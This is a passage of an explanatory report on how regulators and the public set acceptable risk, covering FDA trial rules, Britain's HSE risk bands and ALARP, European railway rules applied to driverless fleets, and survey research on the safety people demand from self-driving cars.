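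Two other drafts from early 2026 would loosen the rules further. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that one, from January, would let some companies run Bayesian trials without fixing the chance of a false positive at the usual level, if the FDA agrees in advance. The other sets out a route to approval, based on a "plausible mechanism", for treatments tailored to individual patients with rare diseases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

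*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials worried about how the agency had developed and announced the one-trial policy. BioSpace's *It's Official* adds that the dispute had already driven out at least one senior official. Meanwhile, the agency was getting stricter about vaccines. According to AJMC, it had at first refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, then changed its mind the day before it announced the one-trial policy. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, accused the agency of choosing standards according to "political, personal and scientific whims". The burden of a deadly disease can easily justify requiring less evidence for drugs that treat it, but it is hard to see how disease burden would justify requiring less evidence for a new diabetes drug than for a flu vaccine.

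## Nuclear and railway rules for acceptable risk

Reactors and trains can kill people who never agreed to the risk, so their regulators had to decide how much safety was enough long before anyone applied to run a driverless car. Several of them settled on numbers, which draw on a debate that began in 1969 about how to find out what risks people accept.

### What people put up with and what they accept

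In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had, by trial and error, reached an acceptable balance between each technology's benefits and the deaths it causes, so that existing death rates show what people accept. For each activity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with a rough money value of the benefit. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous.

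If Starr was right, a robotaxi faces two very different thresholds, because its passengers choose the risk and the pedestrians around it do not. But people often put up with a risk because they do not know about it or cannot avoid it, so a death rate does not show whether they accepted the risk willingly. Other researchers also reanalyzed Starr's data with slightly different assumptions and got quite different results.

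In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, in Oregon, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. These people thought most of the current risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance between risk and benefit. As Starr had claimed, they would tolerate more risk from more useful activities. But their answers depended on whether a risk was familiar, whether people could control it and how much dread it inspired, as well as on whether people chose it.

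In related work, League members guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than any of the other 29 items, yet they rated it the riskiest. So they were not simply overestimating the usual death toll. Many did, however, expect tens of thousands of deaths in a disastrous year, a factual belief that could be wrong. Driverless cars should rate badly on control and familiarity but better on dread, since a fatal crash usually kills one or two people. Researchers have since measured the effect for driverless cars in surveys with larger samples than one group of Oregon volunteers.

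### Britain's three bands

Britain's rules grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk. The inquiry's 1987 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable (Fingleton, 2025, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*). HSE published them in 1988 and extended the approach to every industry in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

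The framework sorts risks into three bands. For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and inspectors do not normally press for improvements. Anything in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites these limits as a precedent for advanced AI models.

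For workers the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, so HSE makes something like Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks, but with a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. HSE is also stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 a year of an accident that kills 50 people, although at that limit such accidents would kill an average of only one person a century.

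Ordinary driving is risky by these standards. Crashes on American roads killed 39,254 people in 2024, about 1 in 8,700 of the population. That risk would fall into the unacceptable band if a company imposed it on the British public.

Inspectors were supposed to use the boundary at 1 in a million to decide when to stop, but the nuclear industry came to treat it as a target. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) converts it into a radiation dose by assuming that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. Dividing 0.000001 by 0.05 gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds 0.08.

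Fingleton, who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, describes how Hitachi-GE added expensive air filters to a reactor design. The filters cut the dose by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit for the public. On the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) own assumption, that lowers a person's annual risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. In 2006 ONR's predecessor also tightened some dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed. A regulator of driverless cars could do the same, raising the threshold each time a car beats it, even if the next car would still save lives.

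### Gross disproportion as an official error weight

ALARP gets its legal meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of a miner. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble" (quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*). The owner may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and must still take it if the sacrifice is only somewhat greater.

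HSE turns this into arithmetic. It divides the cost of a measure by the money value of the harm the measure would prevent, and compares the result with a "disproportion factor". HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The expected number of deaths is

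20 × 0.00001 × 25 = 0.005.

At £1,336,800 per death (in 2003 prices), preventing the expected deaths is worth £6,684. Adding the injuries brings the total to £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk.

Suppose a device that removes the risk costs £60,000, or 6.5 times the benefit. If the factor is 10, the company has to install it, because the cost is less than 10 times the benefit. After a proportionate share of the cost is assigned to preventing injuries, the company pays about £8.6 million for each death prevented. If road engineers can prevent a death for £1.34 million, the same money would save six people on the roads. At the limit, where the device costs 10 times the benefit, one death caused by the plant counts as much as ten that the money could have prevented elsewhere, which is an error weight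 of 10.

HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures HSE gave the Sizewell inquiry, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Fingleton describes a similar sliding scale in use now, from 10 at the upper safety limit to 1 at the lower one. So the factor depends on how dangerous the plant already is. Someone who thinks a death caused by a machine is morally worse than other deaths would have no reason to lower the factor as the machine became safer.

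HSE also doubles the value of a death from cancer, which looks like an official weight for dread. At a factor of 10, a cancer death therefore counts as 20 ordinary deaths. HSE warns that some estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, so a company that has not used cautious estimates may have to accept a measure that costs up to 30 times the calculated benefit. That figure combines a margin for error with a moral weight.

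### The deaths that ALARP leaves out

The same calculation could apply to a delay. Imagine that six more months of testing would prevent 10 deaths from a driverless fleet's software faults but lead to 60 additional deaths caused by human drivers. If those 60 deaths counted as the harm of testing, a factor of 10 would require the delay, because 60 is less than 10 × 10, but a factor of 2 would not, because 60 is more than 2 × 10.

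HSE's checklist, however, counts only the company's own costs and expressly excludes costs to members of the public. The company could count the fares it lost during the delay, but not the 60 lives. Fingleton notes that a company's ALARP duty covers only hazards it controls. The company does not control other people's driving, so it could not subtract those deaths from the safety benefit either. They count as zero however heavily the disproportion factor weights visible harm.

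Nuclear power has the same problem. One reactor at Hinkley Point C, a station under construction in Somerset, could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, which also damages people's health when burned. Fingleton says regulators cannot consider these benefits in individual decisions, though ministers can when they set the limits.

Fingleton's proposed law would replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate. One factor would be whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. Dropping the old test has some legal support. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* quotes a Supreme Court opinion that called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, though lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts.

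In March 2026 the UK government chose a more cautious approach. It plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, after consulting on how to keep the present level of protection. It will also let ONR consider climate, national security and economic growth. HSE's general framework and its numerical limits will not change.

Counting the benefits of a reactor requires an estimate of what would happen without it. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, two critics of the reform, object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If wind farms could replace the gas sooner, delaying a reactor would do much less harm, just as the other Covid vaccines reduced the harm from pausing one. Regulators also need to know what their own decisions cost, and NERA Economic Consulting suggested in *Economic impact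 of ONR regulation* that ONR should learn more about this.

### Two railway rules

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes ALARP and two other rules, one French and one German. The French rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), requires a new transport system to carry no more total risk than an equivalent existing one. Because the rule limits total risk, a driverless metro could have more accidents at its doors than the line it replaces, provided that it has fewer collisions. Positive risk balance is almost the same idea. The UN and EU vehicle rules covered in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) are stricter, because they use a competent and careful driver as the comparison.

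The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality or MEM, makes no comparison with existing transport. It starts from the lowest death rate at any age, that of children between 5 and 15 in rich countries, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technology should not add noticeably to that. Assuming that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems at once, each may add at most a twentieth of one such death rate:

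0.0002 / 20 = 0.00001,

or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. The figure of 20 is a convention, and changing it to 10 would double the allowance. The starting point is dated as well. In much of western Europe the death rate for these children is now nearer 1 in 10,000, so a strict reading would halve the allowance because doctors and road engineers had saved children's lives.

### Three rules applied to one driverless fleet

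The table compares human drivers with three hypothetical driverless fleets in a country with America's 340 million people and 2024 road deaths. One fleet does all the driving and halves the death rate. Another is much safer than that. A third is twice as dangerous as human drivers but covers only 1% of the miles. The risks are averaged over the whole population.

| System | Deaths a year | Average annual risk | British bands (public) | GAMAB | MEM |
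|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 39,254 | 1 in 8,700 | Unacceptable | The benchmark | Fail |
| Full fleet, half the human rate | 19,627 | 1 in 17,000 | Tolerable if ALARP | Pass | Fail |
| Full fleet, a twelfth of the human rate | 3,271 | 1 in 104,000 | Tolerable if ALARP | Pass | Pass |
| Small fleet, twice the human rate | 785 | 1 in 433,000 | Tolerable if ALARP | Fail | Pass |

MEM would keep out the fleet that halves deaths, even though that fleet would save 19,627 lives a year. It allows only 3,400 deaths a year in a population of this size, so a full fleet has to be about 11.5 times as safe as human drivers. Counting each death the machine causes 11.5 times would set the same threshold. MEM would also admit the dangerous small fleet, which kills about 390 more people a year than human drivers would over the same miles. The rule wrongly withholds one fleet and wrongly approves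 the other because it limits the risk to each person, regardless of whether the machine drives better than people do.

The British bands have a milder version of both faults. A full fleet that killed 35,000 people a year would be unacceptable even though it would save more than 4,000 lives. The small fleet falls well inside the tolerable band, although an inspector applying ALARP might reasonably ask why people could not drive instead.

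Averages also make the small fleet look safer than it is. Someone who rode in it for 10,000 miles a year would face a risk of roughly 1 in 4,200, which exceeds both limits, so a regulator who checked the most exposed riders would catch the problem. But most people near the fleet would be pedestrians and other drivers who encountered it only occasionally, and limits on individual risk would do little to protect them.

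Of the three rules, only GAMAB counts the harm of not having the system, because it uses the deaths caused by human drivers as the standard. Like positive risk balance, though, it leaves out the deaths that occur while a company is proving that its system passes. Once one company's cars are much safer than human drivers, a regulator might also treat them as the existing system and reject a second company's less safe but still useful cars, even for cities where the only alternative is a human driver.

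In some cases the manufacturer can choose the rule. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) notes that EU law requires makers of automated driving systems to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, although nobody has settled what level is reasonable. A company with a small fleet would have reason to prefer a limit per person, and one with a good safety record would prefer a comparison per mile.

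### When the public is wrong about the facts

HSE's doubled value for cancer deaths and its limit on disasters both give weight to the public's fears. It is easiest to judge whether regulators should do this when the fear is plainly mistaken. In 1992 the economist Paul Portney imagined a town called Happyville, where residents believe their drinking water is contaminated but the best experts are confident that it is harmless. The residents still want a treatment plant, and the town's director of environmental protection has to decide whether to build it.

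In *Regulation in Happyville*, Salanié and Treich (2009) compare two kinds of director. A populist maximises welfare according to the residents' beliefs and may well build the water treatment plant, while a paternalist relies on the director's own, correct beliefs. The paternalist should not necessarily refuse to treat water that is already clean, because the residents' fear changes what they do.

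Suppose each resident would buy 100 litres of tap water if nobody were worried, and buys one litre less for each penny of harm they fear from a litre. Residents think every litre does 40p of harm, so they buy only 60. The 40 litres they give up would have been worth between 0p and 40p more than their price, or 20p on average, so each resident loses £8 of real benefit. A treatment that removes the fear is therefore worth £8 per resident to the paternalist, even though it does nothing to the water.

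The populist also counts that £8 and adds 40p of imagined harm for each of the 60 litres that residents still drink, for a total of £32. Both directors build the plant if it costs £5 per resident, but only the populist builds it if it costs £20.

The paternalist can even value a clean-up more than the populist does. Suppose fear has cut each resident's purchases to 20 litres, and a partial clean-up would reduce the fear by a penny per litre. The populist values this at about 20p per resident, a penny for each litre still bought. The paternalist values it at about 80p, because each resident would buy another litre of harmless water that is worth 80p more to them than its price.

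Driverless cars could present the same problem. Suppose the country drives 100 billion miles a year, over which human drivers would cause 1,190 deaths and the driverless car 595. If 60% of travel switches to the car, deaths fall to 833 a year. Suppose also that extra independent testing would delay release by a year without making the car safer, but would reassure enough people to raise the share to 80%. Deaths would then fall to 714 a year. The delay leads to 357 more deaths in the first year and prevents 119 in each later year, so the lives saved equal the lives lost after three years of operation. A regulator who counts all deaths equally and knows that the car is safe might still order the testing.

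This depends on the test changing people's behaviour. If plain information would reassure them just as well, the regulator should provide that and release the car at once. An extra test could also backfire if people take it as a sign that officials are worried. The 20 points of extra use might have come anyway within a couple of years, as passengers told friends about uneventful rides. These are predictions about consequences, like the fear of a backlash, so they are not reasons to raise *w*.

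### Correcting the public or listening to it

In *Risk and Reason* (2002) and later work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that officials should respond to people's values but correct for their mistakes in judging risk. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so one filmed crash can outweigh a great deal of safe driving. When a possible outcome is frightening enough, they pay little attention to how unlikely it is. They also tend to look at one risk at a time and miss the dangers that a precaution creates. Sunstein wants officials to use cost-benefit analysis so that they consider those dangers as well as the original risk.

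There is good evidence that people misjudge risks. *Risk within reason*, a 1990 article by Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, reports that people struggle to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times as large. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) discusses their concern that officials overreact to dramatic hazards such as nuclear accidents and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. She points out that most people who die early do not die in collective disasters.

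Slovic agrees that the public sometimes lacks information, but argues that its idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns, such as who bears a danger and whether they consented to it. He also denies that counting deaths is neutral. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Whether mining became safer depends on which rate matters more, and we can't decide that by calculation. The same problem arises with the driverless fleets, since GAMAB and MEM give different results for them largely because one measures risk per mile and the other per person.

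Sunstein and Slovic agree more than they appear to. Both would correct a false belief about crash rates and give weight to a considered objection to imposing danger on pedestrians. They differ more over how much of the public's extra caution would remain if people were well informed, and how far to trust experts to distinguish the public's mistakes from its values.

The answer depends partly on who bears the risk. If a driverless car halves everyone's chance of dying in a crash, a regulator who bans it because people dread it leaves each of them in greater danger. That is hard to defend unless those people understand the trade-off and still want the ban. A weight above 1 is easier to justify when the car shifts danger from one group to another. The complaint about losing control can also have a factual basis, because a sober, careful driver may be so much safer than average that a car with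 half the average death rate would put them at more risk.

None of this determines the disproportion factor, so someone has to choose it. HSE proposed factors at the Sizewell inquiry, and regulators have since chosen values where none were set. Fingleton thinks elected ministers should define tolerable risk, because doing so means judging how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. Regulators would then apply that definition. This would make the choice of factors more accountable, though ministers who want more power stations have a reason to choose low ones. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) discusses how the reforms might reduce regulatory independence.

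The government accepted the proposal and promised a statement from an expert panel by June 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September. Meanwhile, ONR went ahead with a consultation on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. The consultation closed on September 18 (announced in nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026), before ministers had supplied the definitions that those principles are meant to follow.

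## Experiments on how much safety people demand from machines

Surveys in China and South Korea suggest that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. No respondent named that figure. The researchers calculated it from the risks people said they would accept, and it is easy to overinterpret.

### How a survey produced the figure

Liu, Yang and Xu (2018), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Interviewers approached them in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. One group of 239 judged risks from human-driven cars, and the other 260 judged the same risks from self-driving cars. Everyone rated a series of death rates, between 1 in 1,000 people a year and 1 in 10 million, each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The last two answers counted as acceptance.

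Let *A* be the share of respondents who accept a risk and *f* the yearly chance of death. In both groups, *A* fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of *f* rose. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, give the fitted lines:

human drivers: *A* = −0.535 − 0.079 ln *f*

self-driving cars: *A* = −0.539 − 0.072 ln *f*

Setting *A* to 0.5 and solving for *f* gives the risk that half the respondents would accept. With unrounded coefficients, this is 2.1 deaths per million people a year for human drivers and 0.5 for self-driving cars, so the self-driving car has to be a little over four times as safe.

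The difference of opinion behind this ratio is fairly small. When half the respondents would accept a given risk from human drivers, about 40% would accept the same risk from self-driving cars. But acceptance rises slowly as risk falls. Halving the risk from self-driving cars raises acceptance by 0.072 × ln 2, or about 5 percentage points, so closing the 10-point gap requires cutting the risk to a quarter.

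The ratio therefore depends on how well people understand small numbers. If each halving of the risk had persuaded only half as many people, closing the same 10-point gap would have taken four halvings, and the reported result would have been that people want cars to be 16 times as safe. People struggle to tell very small risks apart, as Zeckhauser and Viscusi noted, which could inflate the ratio even if it affected both groups equally.

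Liu, Wang and Vincent used the same method with 549 people in South Korea. The two lines are not parallel in either country, so the ratio depends on what share of the public must be satisfied with the car.

| Share who must accept the risk of death | Ratio in South Korea | Ratio in China |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 8.7 | 6.4 |

The average ratio for injuries was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. For property damage, it was 3.5 in both countries. Neither sample is nationally representative. The Korean survey is the only new evidence on deaths, because the Chinese figures in the later paper come from the original 499 people.

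Respondents were unhappy with human drivers too, though they presumably kept using the roads. The World Health Organization estimated China's actual road death rate at 188 per million people a year, about 90 times the rate half the respondents would accept from human drivers and nearly 380 times the rate half would accept from self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu derived a second, stricter criterion from this, that self-driving cars should cut today's traffic risk by two orders of magnitude. But most of that reduction reflects dissatisfaction with ordinary traffic, because the risk respondents would accept from self-driving cars was about a quarter of what they would accept from human drivers.

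### Distrust and dread

The ratio alone does not show whether people give machine deaths more weight or doubt the safety figures. Liu and colleagues looked for the reason by asking 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride. Some read about a taxi driver with the average safety performance of all human drivers, and the rest read about a self-driving car with the same performance. The students rated their fear and dread, their trust in the driving and how acceptable they found the risk, each from 1 to 10.

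Acceptance was 0.73 points lower for the self-driving car, trust was 1.00 point lower, and fear and dread were 2.34 points higher. Fear and dread differed most, but they did not explain the gap in acceptance. The statistical model estimates each factor's contribution by multiplying the difference in that factor between the cars by the change in acceptance that goes with each point of it, holding the other factors constant. For trust, that is −1.00 × 0.47, or about two thirds of the gap. For fear and dread, it is 2.34 × 0.10, which is positive and so would raise acceptance, but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After accounting for trust, frightened students were about as likely as calm ones to call the risk acceptable.

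In a survey of 273 Korean students, acceptance followed the same pattern, but willingness to ride did not. Fear and dread accounted for 1.19 points of the gap of about 1.5 in willingness to ride, and trust for only 0.39. Dread may therefore matter more to a company selling rides than to a regulator deciding what risk is acceptable.

The main weakness of these studies is that the researchers measured trust but did not vary it, so students who trusted the car may also have differed in other ways that affected their acceptance. The trust question is also ambiguous. Students rated how much they trusted the car's driving performance, which they had just read was equal to the human average. A low rating may just mean that they did not believe this. If so, better evidence could remove much of the extra demand for safety.

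To check the ratio, Liu and colleagues asked 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver. Their acceptance averaged 4.61, compared with 4.62 for the human-driven taxi in the earlier survey. This only weakly supports the ratio, because the gap at equal safety had been about half a point, and a taxi twice as safe might also have closed it. Fear and dread were still almost two points higher for the self-driving taxi.

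Liu and colleagues do not want regulators to adopt their ratio directly. They accept that such a strict threshold could lead to many deaths and keep self-driving cars from getting the road experience they need to improve. But they warn that a low threshold could backfire, because in other research people judged crashes involving self-driving cars more severe than equivalent ordinary crashes.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

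In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three American surveys with 4,566 people in total, and published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than the average human driver their driver would have to be before they would ride. Half were asked about a self-driving car from Uber or Lyft, and the rest about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average human driver.

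The same people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. In Bonnefon's own account, *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, 93% thought they were at least 10% safer than the average driver.

Many of them could have been right, at least about being safer than average, because a small number of very dangerous drivers can raise the average accident rate so much that most people fall below it. The scale also didn't let anyone rate themselves worse than average. The second study therefore asked 896 people to rank themselves against other American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them, although only half of all drivers can be in the safer half.

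In both studies, people who rated their own driving highly demanded more safety from a self-driving car. This makes sense for someone who really is an excellent driver. But 19 people in the second study would ride in a self-driving car that ranked among the worst 1% of drivers, while only one person would accept a human driver that bad. Shariff and colleagues suspect that the 19 were enthusiasts.

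If overconfidence causes the high demands, correcting it should lower them. The third study tested this in May 2018, two months after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Half of 1,925 online workers read that people tend to overrate themselves, with driving as one example. They put themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for those who had not read this. They also demanded less safety from a human driver, but their demands on a self-driving car barely changed.

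Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the extra demand on machines. The link in the first two studies may partly reflect how people use a slider, since someone who drags one marker far to the right may do the same with the next. However, a short text may have changed how people described their driving without changing how safe they felt at the wheel.

In the third study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. This gap is hard to compare with "four to five times as safe", though it sounds much smaller, because converting a rank into a crash rate requires knowing how risk varies among drivers.

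Shariff and colleagues asked people what they would ride in, not what they would allow on the road. Someone who would never ride in a car 10% safer than average might still want it to replace a drunk driver in the next lane. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that researchers have overwhelmingly asked how risky people find automated cars, and rarely how risky they find the human drivers around them. It cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than drivers did.

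### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both or did neither. Then everyone chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

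The model was more accurate, but people who had seen it work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among people who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

The result held when people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. In the first airline experiment, however, the drop was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model perform better. Some earlier, similar studies had also given weaker results, so Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,036 people and found a clear effect.

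These people did not start out hostile to algorithms, since those who had not seen the model work had more confidence in it than in themselves. Similarly, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews evidence that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and then lose trust quickly after even a minor error. A company that advertises its cars as almost incapable of crashing may therefore worsen the reaction to its first crash.

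Giving people some control over an algorithm's predictions reduces their aversion to using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) told 288 people that a model for predicting school test results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people could not change the model's predictions, 32% chose to use it. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions. People who could adjust each prediction changed it by less than 5 percentiles on average, and they predicted more accurately than the group that could not make changes. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model.

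A robotaxi could offer passengers something similar, such as a choice between a faster and a more cautious route, without reducing safety much. Letting them drive might reduce it much more, and neither option would give pedestrians any control.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Telling people that algorithms can learn reduced this aversion. Driverless car companies can make a good case that their cars learn, because one car's mistake can lead to a fix for the whole fleet, while a human driver's mistake teaches very few other drivers. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin reports in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that Waymo updated its whole fleet after one of its cars, which was empty, drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026.

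Distrust of a machine is hard to separate from confidence in oneself. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 45% of a sample of the American public rejected correct advice from an algorithm, as did 44% of a sample from the US military academy at West Point. Some of them may have rejected it because they were sure of their first answer. Dietvorst and colleagues found people more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. That comparison was between experiments, but it suggests that the aversion may be weaker for a taxi passenger, who is not driving whether a person or a machine drives.

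### Dividing the blame

People sometimes judge machines no more harshly than humans. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver steered while the other watched and could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. When only the second driver erred, by taking over and swerving into the pedestrian, people blamed a machine about as much as a human.

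*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a preprint, found that people blamed a human driver more than a machine driver when both failed to avoid a pedestrian. The gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies but only 2.6 in the largest, which had 2,000 participants, so the typical effect may be small. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain the gap in blame. A machine that shared control with a person also received less blame (about 49 or 60 points, depending on its role) than one that drove alone (76).

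Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with the makers of partly automated cars. If so, the public could demand too much safety from driverless taxis and too little from cars that their owners must supervise.

*People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study that found the opposite: people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. Beliefs about what the car can do may partly explain the disagreement, since *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2024) reports that these beliefs determine blame.

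*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* asked 396 people about vehicles hitting pedestrians. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they blamed its user little and the manufacturer and the government a lot. They also blamed the government more when the crash was severe. This gives officials the same reason for caution that critics attribute to the FDA, though the study did not ask whether people would also blame the government for deaths that a driverless car would have prevented.

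### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from an action as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself kill. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even if the vaccine would kill fewer children than the disease. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later disputed this and found little sign of the bias when they changed how they asked the question.

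A regulator faces the same kind of choice with a car that halves road deaths as with a vaccine that kills 5 children where the disease would have killed 10, because refusing either leaves more people dead.

A related experiment, described by Shariff and colleagues, suggests a very large error weight. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff offered people two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of being ineffective. The other had a 1% chance of being ineffective and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. People chose the first. Among 10,000 people, that choice leaves 100 more unprotected to spare one from harm by the vaccine. If both harms are equally bad, the implied weight is 100 if all of those 100 people would catch the disease, and 10 if only one in ten would.

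But both options in that experiment were vaccines, so people were not choosing between acting and doing nothing. Koehler and Gershoff attribute the result to *betrayal aversion*, a particular dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect. They also found that people awarded higher damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Shariff and colleagues suspect that companies invite the same reaction when they sell self-driving cars mainly on safety.

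Neither of the large car surveys measured omission bias. Liu's and Shariff's respondents compared human drivers with self-driving cars, and hitting a pedestrian is an act in both cases. A regulator chooses between releasing the car and withholding it. Someone who wants the car to be four times as safe as a taxi driver might blame a regulator equally for approving a bad car and for banning a good one, or much more for the approval. The surveys cannot distinguish these two views, so the safety ratio they report is a poor estimate of *w*.

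### What the extra demand expresses

Miscalculation is the easiest explanation to test, because an experimenter can correct the mistake and ask again. Shariff and colleagues did this for overconfidence, and the safety people demanded from machines did not change. None of these studies tried to correct mistakes about small probabilities, for example by showing the yearly deaths as dots on a map. If that made people respond more strongly to each halving of risk, Liu's ratio might fall even though their opinions about machines had not changed.

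Distrust is a better-supported explanation, since it accounted for much of the gap in both student surveys. But those students rated the car's driving, and they may have viewed the company behind it differently. A better experiment would describe the same car and safety record to everyone and vary only whether the manufacturer or an independent laboratory vouches for the record. If people demanded less safety when the laboratory vouched for it, a regulator could meet part of the public's demand by auditing the company's data, without requiring a safer car.

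People may also fear that many cars will fail together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, several Waymos stopped at the same dark intersections because remote staff could not answer their requests quickly enough. Slotkin says nobody was hurt, but a shared fault in the brakes or steering could be much worse. Liu's respondents saw only death rates, not whether the deaths would happen one at a time or together. An experiment could hold the yearly total fixed and vary how many deaths happen at once. The fear would not be irrational, and Britain's HSE already sets a stricter limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

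Slotkin thinks the lack of a responsible person matters, because we can forgive only someone who could have acted differently. The blame experiments offer some support, since people blamed the machine less when there was also a human driver. However, the experiments measured blame after a crash, and people can blame a company severely for one death while still preferring its cars. To test Slotkin's idea, researchers could tell some respondents that a named executive would answer in court for every death, and see whether those respondents accepted more risk than the others.

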